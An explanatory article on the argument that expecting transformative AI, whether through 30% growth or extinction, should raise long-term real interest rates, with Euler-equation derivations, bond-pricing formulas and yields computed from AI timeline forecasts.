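# Why expecting transformative AI should raise real interest rates: the consumption-smoothing argument

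## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

The consumption-smoothing argument uses the bond market to forecast AI progress. It holds that if investors expected AI to make people enormously richer within a few decades, or to kill them, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates would have to be much higher than they are. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. They concluded that market prices did not reflect a high probability of such AI within the following 30 to 50 years. If the markets were wrong, they wrote, anyone who bet against them stood to make a great deal of money.

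### Bonds, yields and the supply of saving

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The buyer pays money today, and the issuer, often a government, promises fixed payments up to a set date, called the bond's maturity. The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond to maturity. Because the payments are fixed, the yield rises when the price falls. For example, a bond that pays $100 in one year yields about 5% if it sells for $95 and about 11% if it sells for $90.

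Most bonds promise money, and inflation reduces what that money buys. The real interest rate, written r, is the return after inflation, measured in goods. The yield on an inflation-linked bond is close to this rate because the bond's payments rise with consumer prices. In the US, these bonds are called TIPS. A 30-year inflation-linked bond with a yield of 1.6% turns $100 into about $161 of today's purchasing power. Chow and his co-authors rely mainly on such bonds because the alternative is to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from an ordinary bond's yield, and they think most such estimates are poor.

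Household saving supplies money for loans. Households put money into banks, pension funds and bonds, and it ends up with governments, firms and home buyers. The interest rate settles where the amount people want to lend equals the amount others want to borrow. If many savers decide to spend instead, borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate.

Expectations matter because of consumption smoothing, the preference for a steady standard of living. People save when they expect to be poorer later, and save less or borrow when they expect to be richer. Economists attribute this preference to marginal utility, the value to a person of one more unit of consumption, which they usually assume falls as consumption rises.

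### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI (TAI) began as an informal term. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used it in 2016 for AI that affects the human trajectory at least as profoundly as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. That definition is hard to use in an economic model, so Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, split the term into two cases. Aligned TAI, which pursues goals that match human values, is technology that makes world output grow by more than 30% a year. Unaligned TAI is technology that causes human extinction. The 30% threshold, which they treat as a rough benchmark, comes from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson. An economy growing at that rate doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with 35 years at 2% growth.

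Consumption that grows by 30% a year increases almost fourteenfold in a decade. A person who expects to become that much richer gains little from saving $100 now.

Chow and colleagues illustrate the case of death with someone who believes that humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct next year and that otherwise her income will stay the same. At a real interest rate of zero, she can borrow $10 and expect to repay $5 on average, because she repays nothing if humanity goes extinct. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the rate reaches 100%, because she then owes $20 if she survives, or $10 on average. If everyone shared her belief, nobody would lend to her at a lower rate.

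Both cases push the rate up, so the argument doesn't require a view on whether advanced AI will be safe. For the same reason, we could not tell from a high yield which case investors expected. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show this for the extremes of extinction and unlimited consumption. In their model, owning assets stops mattering after a random date. What people enjoy or suffer after that date doesn't affect asset prices, so both outcomes have the same effect on bonds.

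The two definitions also leave out a wide range of outcomes in between, such as AI raising growth to 5% or causing a catastrophe that most people survive. Expecting such a catastrophe tends to *lower* real rates, because people save more to protect themselves against bad times (precautionary saving). The paper acknowledges this effect. The argument therefore depends on the danger being extinction and nothing less.

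### The premises and the evidence on each

In words, the argument runs as follows.

1. TAI would bring either explosive growth or human extinction.
2. People who expect either one have less reason to save.
3. When people want to save less, long-term real interest rates rise.
4. Bond prices reflect what investors know, including what they know about AI.
5. Long-term real interest rates are low.
6. Therefore markets do not expect TAI soon.

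"Markets" here means the investors whose trades set bond prices, with wealthier investors counting for more. "Soon" does not mean a fixed number of years. The authors are most confident about the ten years after they wrote and less confident about 30 or 50 years. They call their argument one model among several that a forecaster should weigh.

One objection is that growth might enrich only a few people, in which case everyone else would go on saving. Chow et al. reply that those few would be rich enough to dominate asset prices, and that an economy could not grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everybody. Later models give conflicting results. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that a household's wealth when TAI is invented determines its share of the automated labour, and finds substantially higher interest rates before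 TAI arrives. In a 2026 model by the same economist, as Andrews and Farboodi describe it, AI shifts wealth towards people who hold risky assets, while the people who price safe bonds may end up consuming less, so bond yields can fall even as economic growth speeds up.

The closest evidence that expectations change saving comes from individuals in Malawi, who saved more and spent more on schooling when a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. This is only indirect evidence about world interest rates, because it shows how households respond to their own prospects. The evidence linking growth to rates comes from regressions across many countries. Real rates are higher where forecasters expect faster growth, though most of the variation in rates has other causes.

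The premise about what bond prices reflect supports two conclusions. The first, about market expectations, requires only that investors act on whatever they believe about AI. The second is that if markets do not expect TAI soon, perhaps nobody should. This requires the efficient market hypothesis, according to which prices already incorporate all public information. A commenter under the post objected that traders probably have no probability for TAI in mind. If the commenter is right, the conclusion about market expectations is true but useless for forecasting TAI.

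There is now some evidence that investors do not ignore AI completely. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading AI laboratories released major models, and found that long-term US government yields moved by more than chance would explain. However, the yields fell, which fits poorly with the view that good news about AI progress raises rates.

Long-term real rates were clearly low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They quote a 30-year US real rate of 1.6% for the end of 2022; it had averaged 0.7% over that year and had been below zero in March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of -2.4%, which means a buyer who lends £100 gets back about £30 of purchasing power. No real rate in Chow and colleagues' data had ever exceeded 5%, whereas the AI forecast they took as a baseline would, in their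 model, have added about three percentage points to the 30-year rate.

Rates have since risen, which could mean that investors have begun to take TAI into account. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had faded. Many US estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up the daily changes in four such estimates over three-day windows around AI model releases, and found that the estimates fell in those windows by between 0.23 and 0.35 percentage points in total. News about government deficits accounted for only about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss beliefs that spread slowly, through company earnings calls or rumour, so it does not rule out AI as a cause,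 but the rise gives little support to the idea that bond investors now expect TAI. In an interview recorded at the end of March 2026, the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations are not yet reflected in interest rates.

### From forum post to working paper

The post *AGI and the EMH* (artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis) appeared on 10 January 2023. Its subtitle asserts that markets are not expecting aligned or unaligned AI in the next 30 years.

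By 1 November, Chow and colleagues had turned it into a draft paper. They dropped the advice on how to bet against government bonds and the exercise in which they fed a published AI forecast into a model of interest rates. They added a survey of economic theories, including some in which the link between growth and rates fails, and a set of professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. They also softened the conclusion to say that monitoring real rates is a promising way to forecast TAI. In the abstract, they claim evidence that higher growth expectations *cause* higher real rates, but the section meant to establish this, using patent announcements, contained only a sentence stating the result, without data, and the words "In progress".

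By January 2025 the paper had been retitled "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates". That month, the economics blog Marginal Revolution restated the argument in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* and objected that economic growth "is not really one thing". The latest version dates from June 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it reports that medium-term real rates are positively correlated, across countries, with both expected and realised growth, whereas earlier research using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation had found a modest or even negative relationship. An appendix covers three exceptions, all present in the 2023 draft, in which rising growth expectations could leave real yields flat or falling: people may judge their consumption against what others consume, they may be short-sighted, or a stream of new goods may keep extra spending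 valuable. The central claim has not changed. Christensen and Rudebusch's summary of the 2026 version would also fit the original post: either rapid growth or a rogue existential risk would raise long-term real rates through consumption smoothing.

### Why interest rates and not share prices

Chow and colleagues look for beliefs about AI in interest rates mainly for two reasons, although share prices look like the more natural place to search. First, extinction would make shares worthless, so a rising chance of aligned TAI and a rising chance of unaligned TAI can move share prices in opposite directions and cancel out, while both push interest rates up. Second, faster growth raises both the profits that shareholders can expect and the interest rate at which they discount those profits, or mark them down for arriving later. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of intertemporal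 substitution (EIS), a measure of how strongly people's planned consumption growth responds to the interest rate. The standard formula is r = ρ + ηg, where r is the interest rate, ρ is time preference, g is consumption growth and η is one divided by the EIS. If the EIS is one half, an extra point of growth adds two points to the discount rate, so shares fall if profits grow only one point faster. If the EIS is two, the discount rate rises by only half a point, and the same growth in profits makes shares rise. News of faster growth therefore lowers share prices when the EIS is below one. In one sentence of the 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues mistakenly write that this happens when the EIS is greater than one, but a few lines later they correctly infer from an estimate of 0.1 that prices would fall strongly.

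The share prices of AI companies may not rise even if investors expect AI to be safe and enormously productive. The company that builds it may not be listed on any exchange, and OpenAI was not when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote their original post. The company may also have promised to cap its profits or give them away, or a government may seize it. A safe bond's payments are fixed in advance, so, as Andrews and Farboodi point out, a change in its price reflects a change in how investors value future consumption. A change in a share price could also come from new expectations about profits. In an appendix to the original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add that the real interest rate affects the price of every asset, including shares, because each price is a discounted value of future payments.

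## How growth, death and uncertainty enter the interest rate

The formula r = ρ + ηg comes from the choice between consuming something today and lending it for a year to consume the proceeds later.

### Lending one unit for a year

Suppose a household consumes C₀ this year and will consume C₁ next year. Its utility, or wellbeing, from consuming C in a year is u(C), and its marginal utility is u′(C).

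If the household consumes one unit less today, it loses u′(C₀) of utility. Lending that unit at the real interest rate r gives it 1 + r extra units to consume next year, each adding u′(C₁) of utility. The household gives next year's wellbeing less weight than this year's, dividing it by 1 + ρ, where ρ is its rate of time preference. The gain is therefore worth (1 + r)u′(C₁)/(1 + ρ) to the household today.

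When the gain is larger than the loss, the household should lend more. Each unit lent makes it slightly poorer today and slightly richer next year, which raises u′(C₀) and lowers u′(C₁), until lending another unit no longer helps. When the loss is larger, it should lend less, or borrow, until it reaches the same point. At the best plan, gain and loss are equal:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

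This is the Euler equation, which describes how a household responds to a given interest rate. Finding the rate itself takes one more step. For simplicity, Chow and colleagues assume that the path of consumption is fixed, as if the economy lived on harvests that nobody could store. One household can borrow from another, but all households together cannot eat next year's harvest early. If everyone learns that next year's harvest will be bigger, everyone wants to borrow at the old interest rate and nobody wants to lend. The rate has to rise until households are content to consume only this year's harvest.

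To put numbers on this, economists usually assume that marginal utility falls by about η percent whenever consumption rises by 1%, which means that u′(C) = C^(−η). If η is 1, doubling a household's consumption halves its marginal utility. If η is 2, marginal utility falls to a quarter. With g for the growth of consumption between the two years, the Euler equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η

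For small rates, this is very close to r = ρ + ηg, the Ramsey rule. The rule is exact if all the rates compound continuously instead of once a year. Solving for g gives g = (r − ρ)/η, so a household facing an interest rate one percentage point higher plans for its consumption to grow 1/η points faster. This is why the EIS equals 1/η.

In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set η to 1 and ρ to 1%, and assume that everyone knows the growth rate for certain. Under the Ramsey rule, the interest rate then rises from 3% to 31% when growth rises from 2% to 30%. Yearly compounding barely changes the result, since 1.01 × 1.30 = 1.313. The Ramsey rule is less accurate for larger values of η, and economists disagree about how large η is. With η at 2 and growth at 30%, the rule gives 61% and the exact equation gives 71%.

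### The risk of death

Suppose the household has a probability m of dying before next year. It still loses u′(C₀) when it lends a unit, but it enjoys the proceeds only if it survives, which has a probability of 1 − m. The gain from lending shrinks by that factor, so the interest rate has to be higher:

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η / (1 − m)

For small risks, this is close to r = ρ + ηg + m. A 1% risk of death adds about one percentage point to the rate. When the risk is large, the approximation understates the rate. If ρ and g are both zero and m is 50%, the exact equation gives a rate of 100%, as in the example of the woman who expects a 50% chance of extinction.

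Chow and colleagues include the risk of death in ρ. Their 2023 draft defines δ as the probability of death but multiplies next year's utility by it, which makes sense only if δ is the probability of survival, or 1 − m in the notation used here.

The model has only one household, so its death means human extinction. Ordinary mortality is already part of ρ, and m is the extra risk that everyone dies at once. Investors value a bond's payment only in futures where someone can spend it.

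The formula also lets us compare the effects of the two kinds of TAI. One more percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by η points, and one more point of yearly extinction risk raises it by about one point. If η is 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% has the same effect as a yearly extinction risk of about 22%.

### Uncertain growth

Nobody knows next year's growth rate for certain, let alone whether TAI will arrive. When C₁ is uncertain, the household compares today's loss with the probability-weighted average gain across the futures it considers possible. The Euler equation therefore uses the average of u′(C₁) in place of u′(C₁). This average marginal utility is different from the marginal utility of average consumption.

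For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that consumption grows by 30% next year and a 90% chance that it grows by 2%, with η still at 1 and ρ at 1%. Relative to today, marginal utility is 1/1.30, or 0.77, in the boom and 1/1.02, or 0.98, otherwise. The average is 0.959, so the interest rate is 1.01/0.959 − 1, or about 5.3%. If people instead expected the average growth of 4.8% for certain, the rate would be about 5.8%.

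The rate is lower under uncertainty because an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poor. A bond pays the same amount in every future, and that payment is most useful when growth is low. People therefore value the bond more than they would if average growth were certain, and accept a lower yield. Chow and colleagues describe this as reweighting the probabilities by marginal utility. In the example, the boom has a 10% chance but a weight of 8% in the interest rate. Average growth with the new weights is about 4.2%, which together with time preference gives the 5.3% rate.

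If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve, the average has a simple form:

r = ρ + ηg − ½η²Var

Here, g is the mean of log growth and Var is its variance, which measures how widely growth might differ from that mean. The last term is the effect of precautionary saving. The formula works quite well even for the example above, which has only two possible outcomes. Mean log growth in that example is 4.4% and the variance is 0.0053, so the formula gives a continuously compounded rate of 5.1%, or 5.3% compounded annually.

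News that is good on average can therefore lower interest rates if it adds enough uncertainty, as Andrews and Farboodi (2025) note in *Pricing Transformative AI*, an earlier version of their paper. Suppose people who were certain that consumption would grow by 2% learn that there is a 10% chance it will grow by 30% and a 10% chance it will fall by a fifth. Average growth rises to 2.6%, but the interest rate falls from 3.0% to 2.4% because the possible fall in consumption matters more to them than the larger possible boom.

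In this utility function, η measures both how much people dislike uneven consumption over time and how much they dislike risk. Economists can separate the two with recursive preferences, which are more complicated. According to Chow and colleagues, the effect of growth on the interest rate then still depends on the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), and extinction risk has the same effect as before.

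### Bonds that run for many years

The same reasoning applies to a bond that pays after 10 or 30 years, with C₁ replaced by consumption in the year of payment. For a given maturity, the yield depends on how rich people expect to be when the bond pays, not on how they get there. Chow and colleagues infer that it doesn't matter whether growth speeds up gradually or suddenly, as long as consumption becomes high before the bond matures.

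Uncertainty can matter much more for long bonds. When people are unsure only about growth in individual years, good and bad years partly cancel out, but an error about the growth rate over decades compounds every year. For uncertainty about this long-run rate, Andrews and Farboodi derive a deduction from the yearly interest rate of ½η²Var multiplied by the number of years that the uncertain growth lasts. With η at 1 and a standard deviation of two percentage points, the deduction is 0.02 percentage points over one year and 0.6 over 30 years.

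In Andrews and Farboodi's formula, expected growth and extinction risk shift distant forward rates by the same amount at every maturity, while the deduction for uncertainty increases with maturity. Economists can therefore compare maturities to separate changes in uncertainty from changes in the other two, but they can't separate growth from extinction this way. The formula treats the growth rate and the date after which assets stop mattering as independent. Andrews and Farboodi concede that this is unlikely, because more effective AI would probably bring that date closer.

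The example with a 10% chance of a boom shows how much the length of the bond matters. In the table, η is 1 and ρ is 1%. For the ten-year bond, the first year's growth rate lasts the whole decade, and any extinction happens in the first year.

| What people expect | One-year yield | Ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% chance of 30% growth, otherwise 2% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
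| The same average consumption at maturity, but for certain | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| 10% chance of extinction, otherwise 2% growth | 14.5% | 4.1% |

Over one year, extinction has a far larger effect than a boom on how much a bond's payoff is worth to someone buying it now, but over ten years the two effects are almost the same. A year of 30% growth reduces the marginal utility of consumption by less than a quarter, while extinction reduces it to zero. After a decade of 30% annual growth, people are so rich that one more unit of consumption is worth only 7% of what it is worth today.

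A 10% chance of TAI cannot reduce the price of the bond by more than 10%, however fast the economy would then grow, because the bond keeps its value in the other 90% of futures. On a ten-year bond, a 10% price fall adds only about 1.1 percentage points to the yield. The 10.6% yield in the third row is misleading because a few extremely rich futures pull up average consumption without much effect on the bond's value. For long yields to rise a great deal, people have to think TAI is likely, since expecting it to bring even faster growth adds almost nothing.

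### What the derivation assumes

The derivation depends on marginal utility falling as consumption rises. If it doesn't fall, because people compare their consumption with others' or because new goods keep appearing, faster growth does not reduce the desire to save, but the prospect of extinction still does.

The household must also be able to borrow as much as it likes at the rate r. Someone who expects to be rich next year but cannot get a loan consumes less today than she would like. Her marginal utility today stays above the value of lending, so the interest rate can be below ρ + ηg and she cannot borrow to take advantage of it.

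Treating the whole economy as one household is a strong assumption. Andrews and Farboodi justify it by assuming complete markets, meaning that people can insure against every possible event. People then trade until they all place the same value on future consumption relative to consumption today, so anyone's Euler equation gives the same interest rate. But real people can't insure themselves against losing their wages to AI. In Caleb Maresca's model with many different households, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

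Even without TAI, the simple formula tends to predict an interest rate higher than the market rate. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on how much TAI would change the rate rather than on the rate's level.

### When generations overlap

The single household in the Ramsey rule lives forever unless humanity goes extinct. In an overlapping-generations model, people work, retire and die, and each generation works while the previous one lives on its savings. Chow and colleagues consider a simple version in which each person lives for two periods and η is 1. They state, without deriving it, that the interest rate is ρ + g plus a term that depends on population growth and on the share of income that goes to owners of capital. The rate rises one for one with g, as in the Ramsey rule when η is 1.

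In the standard version, where only the young earn wages, expected growth raises the interest rate by making investment more profitable. When η is 1, the young save the same fraction of their wages whatever growth or interest rate they expect. Their savings pay for machines and buildings that the next generation will work with. If that generation is more productive, each machine produces more and its owner earns a higher return. Chow and colleagues attribute the higher interest rate to lower saving, as they do in the other models, which isn't quite right for growth in this version. A higher risk of death does work through saving, since young people who doubt that they will live to be old put less aside, and capital becomes scarcer.

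Baker, Delong and Krugman (2005), in *Asset Returns and Economic Growth*, applied the same reasoning about investment to a slowdown in US growth. They argued that a slowdown would probably lower the extra output from each unit of capital, and that investors should therefore not expect past returns to continue. They also explained that better technology and a larger labour force both make businesses willing to pay more for capital. Even if households go on saving as before, this is a reason to expect higher interest rates under aligned TAI, though not in the case of extinction.

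### Why the sign changes in the short run

People who follow central bank news may find it odd that high interest rates should go with fast growth, because central banks raise rates to slow spending and often succeed.

A central bank can raise the real interest rate for a while because firms adjust prices and wages slowly, and households respond by postponing consumption. If prices and wages adjusted immediately, according to Chow and colleagues, inflation would rise by as much as the central bank raised its rate, and the real rate would not change.

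The Euler equation holds in this case too. Suppose consumption is on course to grow by 2% a year, from 98 last year to 100 this year and 102 next year, with a real interest rate of 3%. The central bank then raises the real rate to 5% for a year. With η at 1 and ρ at 1%, households want their consumption to grow by 4% between this year and next. If they still expect to consume 102 next year, they must cut this year's consumption to about 98. Growth from this year to next is faster, as the equation requires, but only because this year's consumption is lower. Since consumption was also 98 last year, this year's figures will show a high interest rate and about zero growth.

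A high real rate slows the economy only if it is above the natural rate, which nobody can observe directly. After enough years, prices and wages have adjusted, and the remaining effect is that of growth on interest rates. Studies that compare short-term rates with growth over the next year or two can therefore show a weak or negative relationship even if the consumption-smoothing argument is correct, so Chow and colleagues test the argument with long-term real rates.

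## From timeline forecasts to a predicted interest rate

In their original post, Chow and colleagues also calculated how high interest rates would be if investors believed a published forecast of when TAI will arrive. For this, they preferred a model to their simple regression of growth on interest rates, for three reasons. Past data cover growth but not extinction. A regression line fitted to growth rates of a few percent may not hold at 30%. And the data don't show how investors spread their beliefs over many possible arrival dates.

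### The inputs of 2023

The arrival dates came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she estimated how many computations the human brain performs per second and projected when computers would match it. According to Chow and colleagues, her projection gave a median arrival date of 2050, with a 10% chance of TAI arriving before 2030 and a 20% chance of it arriving after 2100. In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

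Chow, Halperin and Mazlish smoothed Cotra's 2022 forecast into a yearly arrival probability of 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. Counting from the start of 2023, this gives a 45% chance of TAI within 20 years and a 63% chance within 30. The cumulative probability passes 50% in 2045, a little later than Cotra's median.

If TAI arrives in the model, it has a 15% chance of being unaligned, in which case everyone dies. That figure was the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. If TAI is aligned, growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30% and stays there. Time preference ρ is 1% and η is 1. The forecasts used here date from 2022 or earlier and matter now mainly because the published results depend on them.

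### The price of a 30-year bond

Take an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment, worth one unit of goods, after T years. Its price today is the value people place on that payment, averaged over all the futures they consider possible. Let hₖ be the arrival probability in year k, and let Sₖ be the probability that TAI has not arrived by the end of year k:

Sₖ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₖ)

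Write q for the unaligned share, g for growth before TAI and G for growth after aligned TAI. There are three kinds of future:

- TAI does not arrive before the bond matures. This has probability S_T, and marginal utility at maturity is (1 + g)^(−ηT) relative to today.
- Aligned TAI arrives in year k. This has probability (1 − q)Sₖ₋₁hₖ. Consumption grows at g for k − 1 years and at G for the remaining T − k + 1.
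- Unaligned TAI arrives. Nobody is left to spend the payment, so this future adds nothing to the price.

Adding these up and discounting for time preference gives

P = (1 + ρ)^(−T) × [ S_T (1 + g)^(−ηT) + (1 − q) Σₖ Sₖ₋₁hₖ (1 + g)^(−η(k−1)) (1 + G)^(−η(T−k+1)) ]

where the sum runs over the years from 1 to T. The yield is the r that solves P = (1 + r)^(−T). Chow and his co-authors put their own formula in a spreadsheet. The version here follows from their description, with fast growth starting in the year TAI arrives.

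With no chance of TAI, a bond that promises 100 units of goods in 30 years is worth 43.4 units today, a yield of 2.8%. With the Cotra probabilities, it is worth 18.2. Scenarios without TAI, which have a 37% probability, contribute 15.9 of this. Scenarios with aligned TAI have a 54% probability but contribute only 2.4, nearly all of it from cases where TAI arrives in the last decade before maturity. The resulting yield is 5.8%, close to the 5.9% that Chow and colleagues report.

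The argument relies on the difference of about three percentage points between the two yields, rather than on either yield alone, because even the 2.8% yield without TAI was well above the market rate at the time.

The predicted yield depends much more on the arrival probability than on the unaligned share. Raising the unaligned share from 0 to 100% raises the yield only from 5.8% to 6.3%. When Chow and co-authors scaled the Cotra probabilities down to a 20% chance of TAI by 2043, the TAI effect on the 30-year rate fell to 1.1 percentage points. With a 10% chance, it was 0.5 points. In the two much faster forecasts they tried, a 50% chance within ten years, with the same yearly probability afterwards, adds 6.5 points to the rate, and a 50% chance within five years adds 13.0.

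### Why the effect is close to the arrival probability

Suppose that a bond lost all its value the moment TAI arrived, whether aligned or not. Its price would then be its price without TAI multiplied by S_T, the chance that TAI has not arrived by maturity. If r₀ is the yield without TAI,

1 + r = (1 + r₀) × S_T^(−1/T)

Taking logarithms shows that the yield rises by −ln(S_T)/T, which is the arrival probability per year, averaged over the life of the bond and compounded continuously. An investor in this world is like someone lending to a borrower who has a yearly chance h of defaulting and repaying nothing, so she wants about h in extra interest.

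For a 50% chance of TAI every ten years, the average is (ln 2)/10, or 6.9% a year, and the published effect is 6.5 percentage points. The rule is about as accurate in the other cases.

| Chance of TAI | Average arrival probability per year | TAI effect from the formula (points) | TAI effect reported by Chow and colleagues (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.6% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
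| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 3.4% | 3.0 | about 3 |
| 50% in ten years | 6.9% | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 50% in five years | 13.9% | 12.7 | 13.0 |

The match looks slightly closer than it is because the yields assume annual compounding, which makes high rates look higher. With continuous compounding, as in the second column, the formula gives an effect of 6.1 percentage points for a 50% chance in ten years.

The effect is smaller than the arrival probability because the bond keeps some value if aligned TAI arrives shortly before it matures. After one year of 30% growth, the payment is worth 78% of what it would have been worth without TAI. After five years it is worth 29%, and after ten years 9%. Added up over all years, these fractions come to about 3.6, so aligned TAI is about as bad for a long bond as extinction 3.6 years later. That delay is only 12% of the life of a 30-year bond, but it matters much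 more for a ten-year bond.

This also explains why the growth rate after TAI matters little once growth is very fast. With the Cotra probabilities, raising growth after TAI from 30% to 100% a year increases the predicted yield from 5.8% to 6.2%. Unlimited growth would give 6.3%, the same as if TAI were certain to cause extinction. Slower growth would lower the yield more noticeably, to 4.8% if aligned TAI brought growth of 10% and to 4.0% if it brought 5%. So the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure of 30%, but it does need growth far above anything rich countries have experienced.

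The yields predicted for the two fastest forecasts depend heavily on the assumed chance of TAI after the first five or ten years. Because the yearly probability stays the same, a 50% chance in five years leaves only a 1 in 64 chance that TAI has not arrived after 30. Someone else might think there is a 50% chance of TAI in the next five years, but that if it fails to arrive by then it will not arrive for many decades. For her, the 30-year bond is worth about half as much as it would be without TAI, which adds only 2.4 points to the yield. Both people have five-year timelines, but their predicted yields are more than ten points apart. The 30-year yield depends mainly on the chance that TAI arrives before the bond matures, so an earlier date adds little unless it also raises that chance.

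Chow and colleagues tested this result by adding a yearly chance that the economy permanently stops growing. With a 20% chance of stagnation by 2053, which they consider unrealistically high, the Cotra probabilities raise the 30-year rate by 2.1 points instead of about three. People who expect to be no richer in 30 years value the bond's payment highly, so even a modest chance of stagnation keeps its price up and the rate down. The same chance of stagnation would lower the rate by about 0.2 points without TAI, so some of the reduction is unrelated to AI.

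The rule of thumb depends on a model with a single household. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model with many households, TAI slightly lowers yields at every maturity, even when firms adopt AI very quickly. The extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%, according to the paper's abstract, which is reproduced on Marginal Revolution.

### Arrival dates in forward rates

A 30-year yield averages over 30 years of arrival probabilities. To see when investors expect TAI, we would look at forward rates, the rates for lending between two future dates. The forward rate fₙ for year n follows from the prices of two bonds, one maturing at the start of that year and one at the end:

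1 + fₙ = Pₙ₋₁ / Pₙ

If TAI made bonds worthless at once, everything that happens before year n would cancel out, leaving

1 + fₙ = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^η / (1 − hₙ)

This is roughly r₀ + hₙ, so the arrival probability in a given year raises that year's forward rate by about the same amount. Andrews and Farboodi's formula for distant forward rates contains the same term, −ln(1 − h).

If all TAI were unaligned, the Cotra probabilities would give forward rates of 4.9% until 2030, 6.0% through 2036 and 7.1% after that. With an 85% chance that TAI is aligned, the forward rate rises smoothly instead of in steps, because a boom lowers the value of later payments gradually. The rate is 3.5% for the first year, 4.6% for the seventh, 5.7% for the fourteenth and 7.1% for the thirtieth.

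The difference is much larger when investors are confident about the date. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance of TAI in the fifth year from now and no chance in any other year. If TAI would cause extinction, the forward rate would be above 100% in the fifth year and normal in all other years. If TAI would cause 30% growth, the rate would jump to about 15% in the fifth year and take ten years to fall back below 5%. Real forecasts spread the probability over decades, which makes both patterns less distinct.

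### Doom and bliss

Andrews and Farboodi extend the similarity between the two kinds of TAI to extreme cases. They call human extinction "doom", and they use "bliss" for growth so fast that material scarcity disappears. Some economic models allow for something like bliss. In their 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues cite work in which AI that automates research leads to infinite output in finite time.

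In their model, owning assets stops mattering after a random date, D. A payment that comes after D adds nothing to anyone's wellbeing, however good or bad life is by then. For a bond that pays after T years, this gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × { Pr(D has not come) × E[u′(C_T)/u′(C₀) if D has not come] }^(−1/T)

where E stands for the average over possible futures. Doom and bliss both enter through the first term in the braces and nowhere else. It follows that no bond price can tell us which of the two investors expect. Shares don't help either, since in this model their payoffs also stop mattering after D.

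We can still learn something about D from prices. Andrews and Farboodi suggest comparing two assets that pay on the same future date, such as an ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one. If investors come to think D is more likely to arrive first and change no other beliefs, both prices fall by the same percentage and their ratio stays the same. If the ratio changes, investors have also changed their beliefs about the futures in which money still matters, for example about inflation.

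Extinction and bliss have exactly the same effect on interest rates only if bliss arrives at once and leaves people with no reason to want more. Growth of 30% a year takes time to have that effect, so short-term yields still differ between growth and extinction, but over 30 years most of the difference disappears. If a breakthrough cut the probability that transformative AI is unaligned from 50% to 10% without changing the Cotra arrival dates, the 30-year yield would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points, even though the risk of extinction would be much lower.

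### What newer forecasts imply

The rule makes it easy to convert other forecasts. If the yearly probability is constant and the median arrival date is M years away, the arrival probability is about ln 2/M per year. Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 corresponds to 2.3% a year, and her 2022 median of 2040 to 3.9%. A survey of 352 AI researchers published in 2018 had a median of 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which corresponds to 1.6% a year.

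Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, now point to much earlier dates. In late July 2026, the median forecast for the announcement of the first general AI system was October 2032, which implies a probability of about 11% a year. If every such system were TAI and the yearly probability stayed constant, the 30-year real rate would be about ten percentage points higher than without TAI. If the half of the probability that falls after October 2032 instead lay beyond the life of the bond, the rate would be 2.4 points higher.

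Another Metaculus question asks whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the forecast has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023. A 95% chance over the 14 years from the end of 2025 works out to about 21% a year, so someone who equated human-level AI with TAI would have to expect real rates above 20%.

Few people seem to equate general AI, as Metaculus defines it, with economic growth of 30% a year. The definition requires a single system to do well on a set of knowledge tests, show general robotic abilities and pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human. A system could do all this without making the economy grow that fast. It might be expensive to run, or regulators might keep it out of much of the economy. The extra output might also go into building more computers for many years rather than into consumption,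 which is what the interest rate depends on.

Allowing for this changes the answer a lot. Suppose an investor is certain that general AI is coming soon but sees only a one in four chance that it leads to explosive growth or extinction before the bond matures. TAI can then lower the price she would pay for a 30-year bond by at most a quarter, which adds about one percentage point to the yield, however soon general AI arrives. Many economists expect AI to have a smaller effect on growth. In a 2023 survey of European economists cited by Chow and colleagues, 64% chose the answer that AI would raise global growth to 4–6% over the next decade, and many of them commented that the increase would probably be smaller. With the Cotra dates, 5% growth after TAI and no risk of extinction, the 30-year rate rises by 0.9 points.

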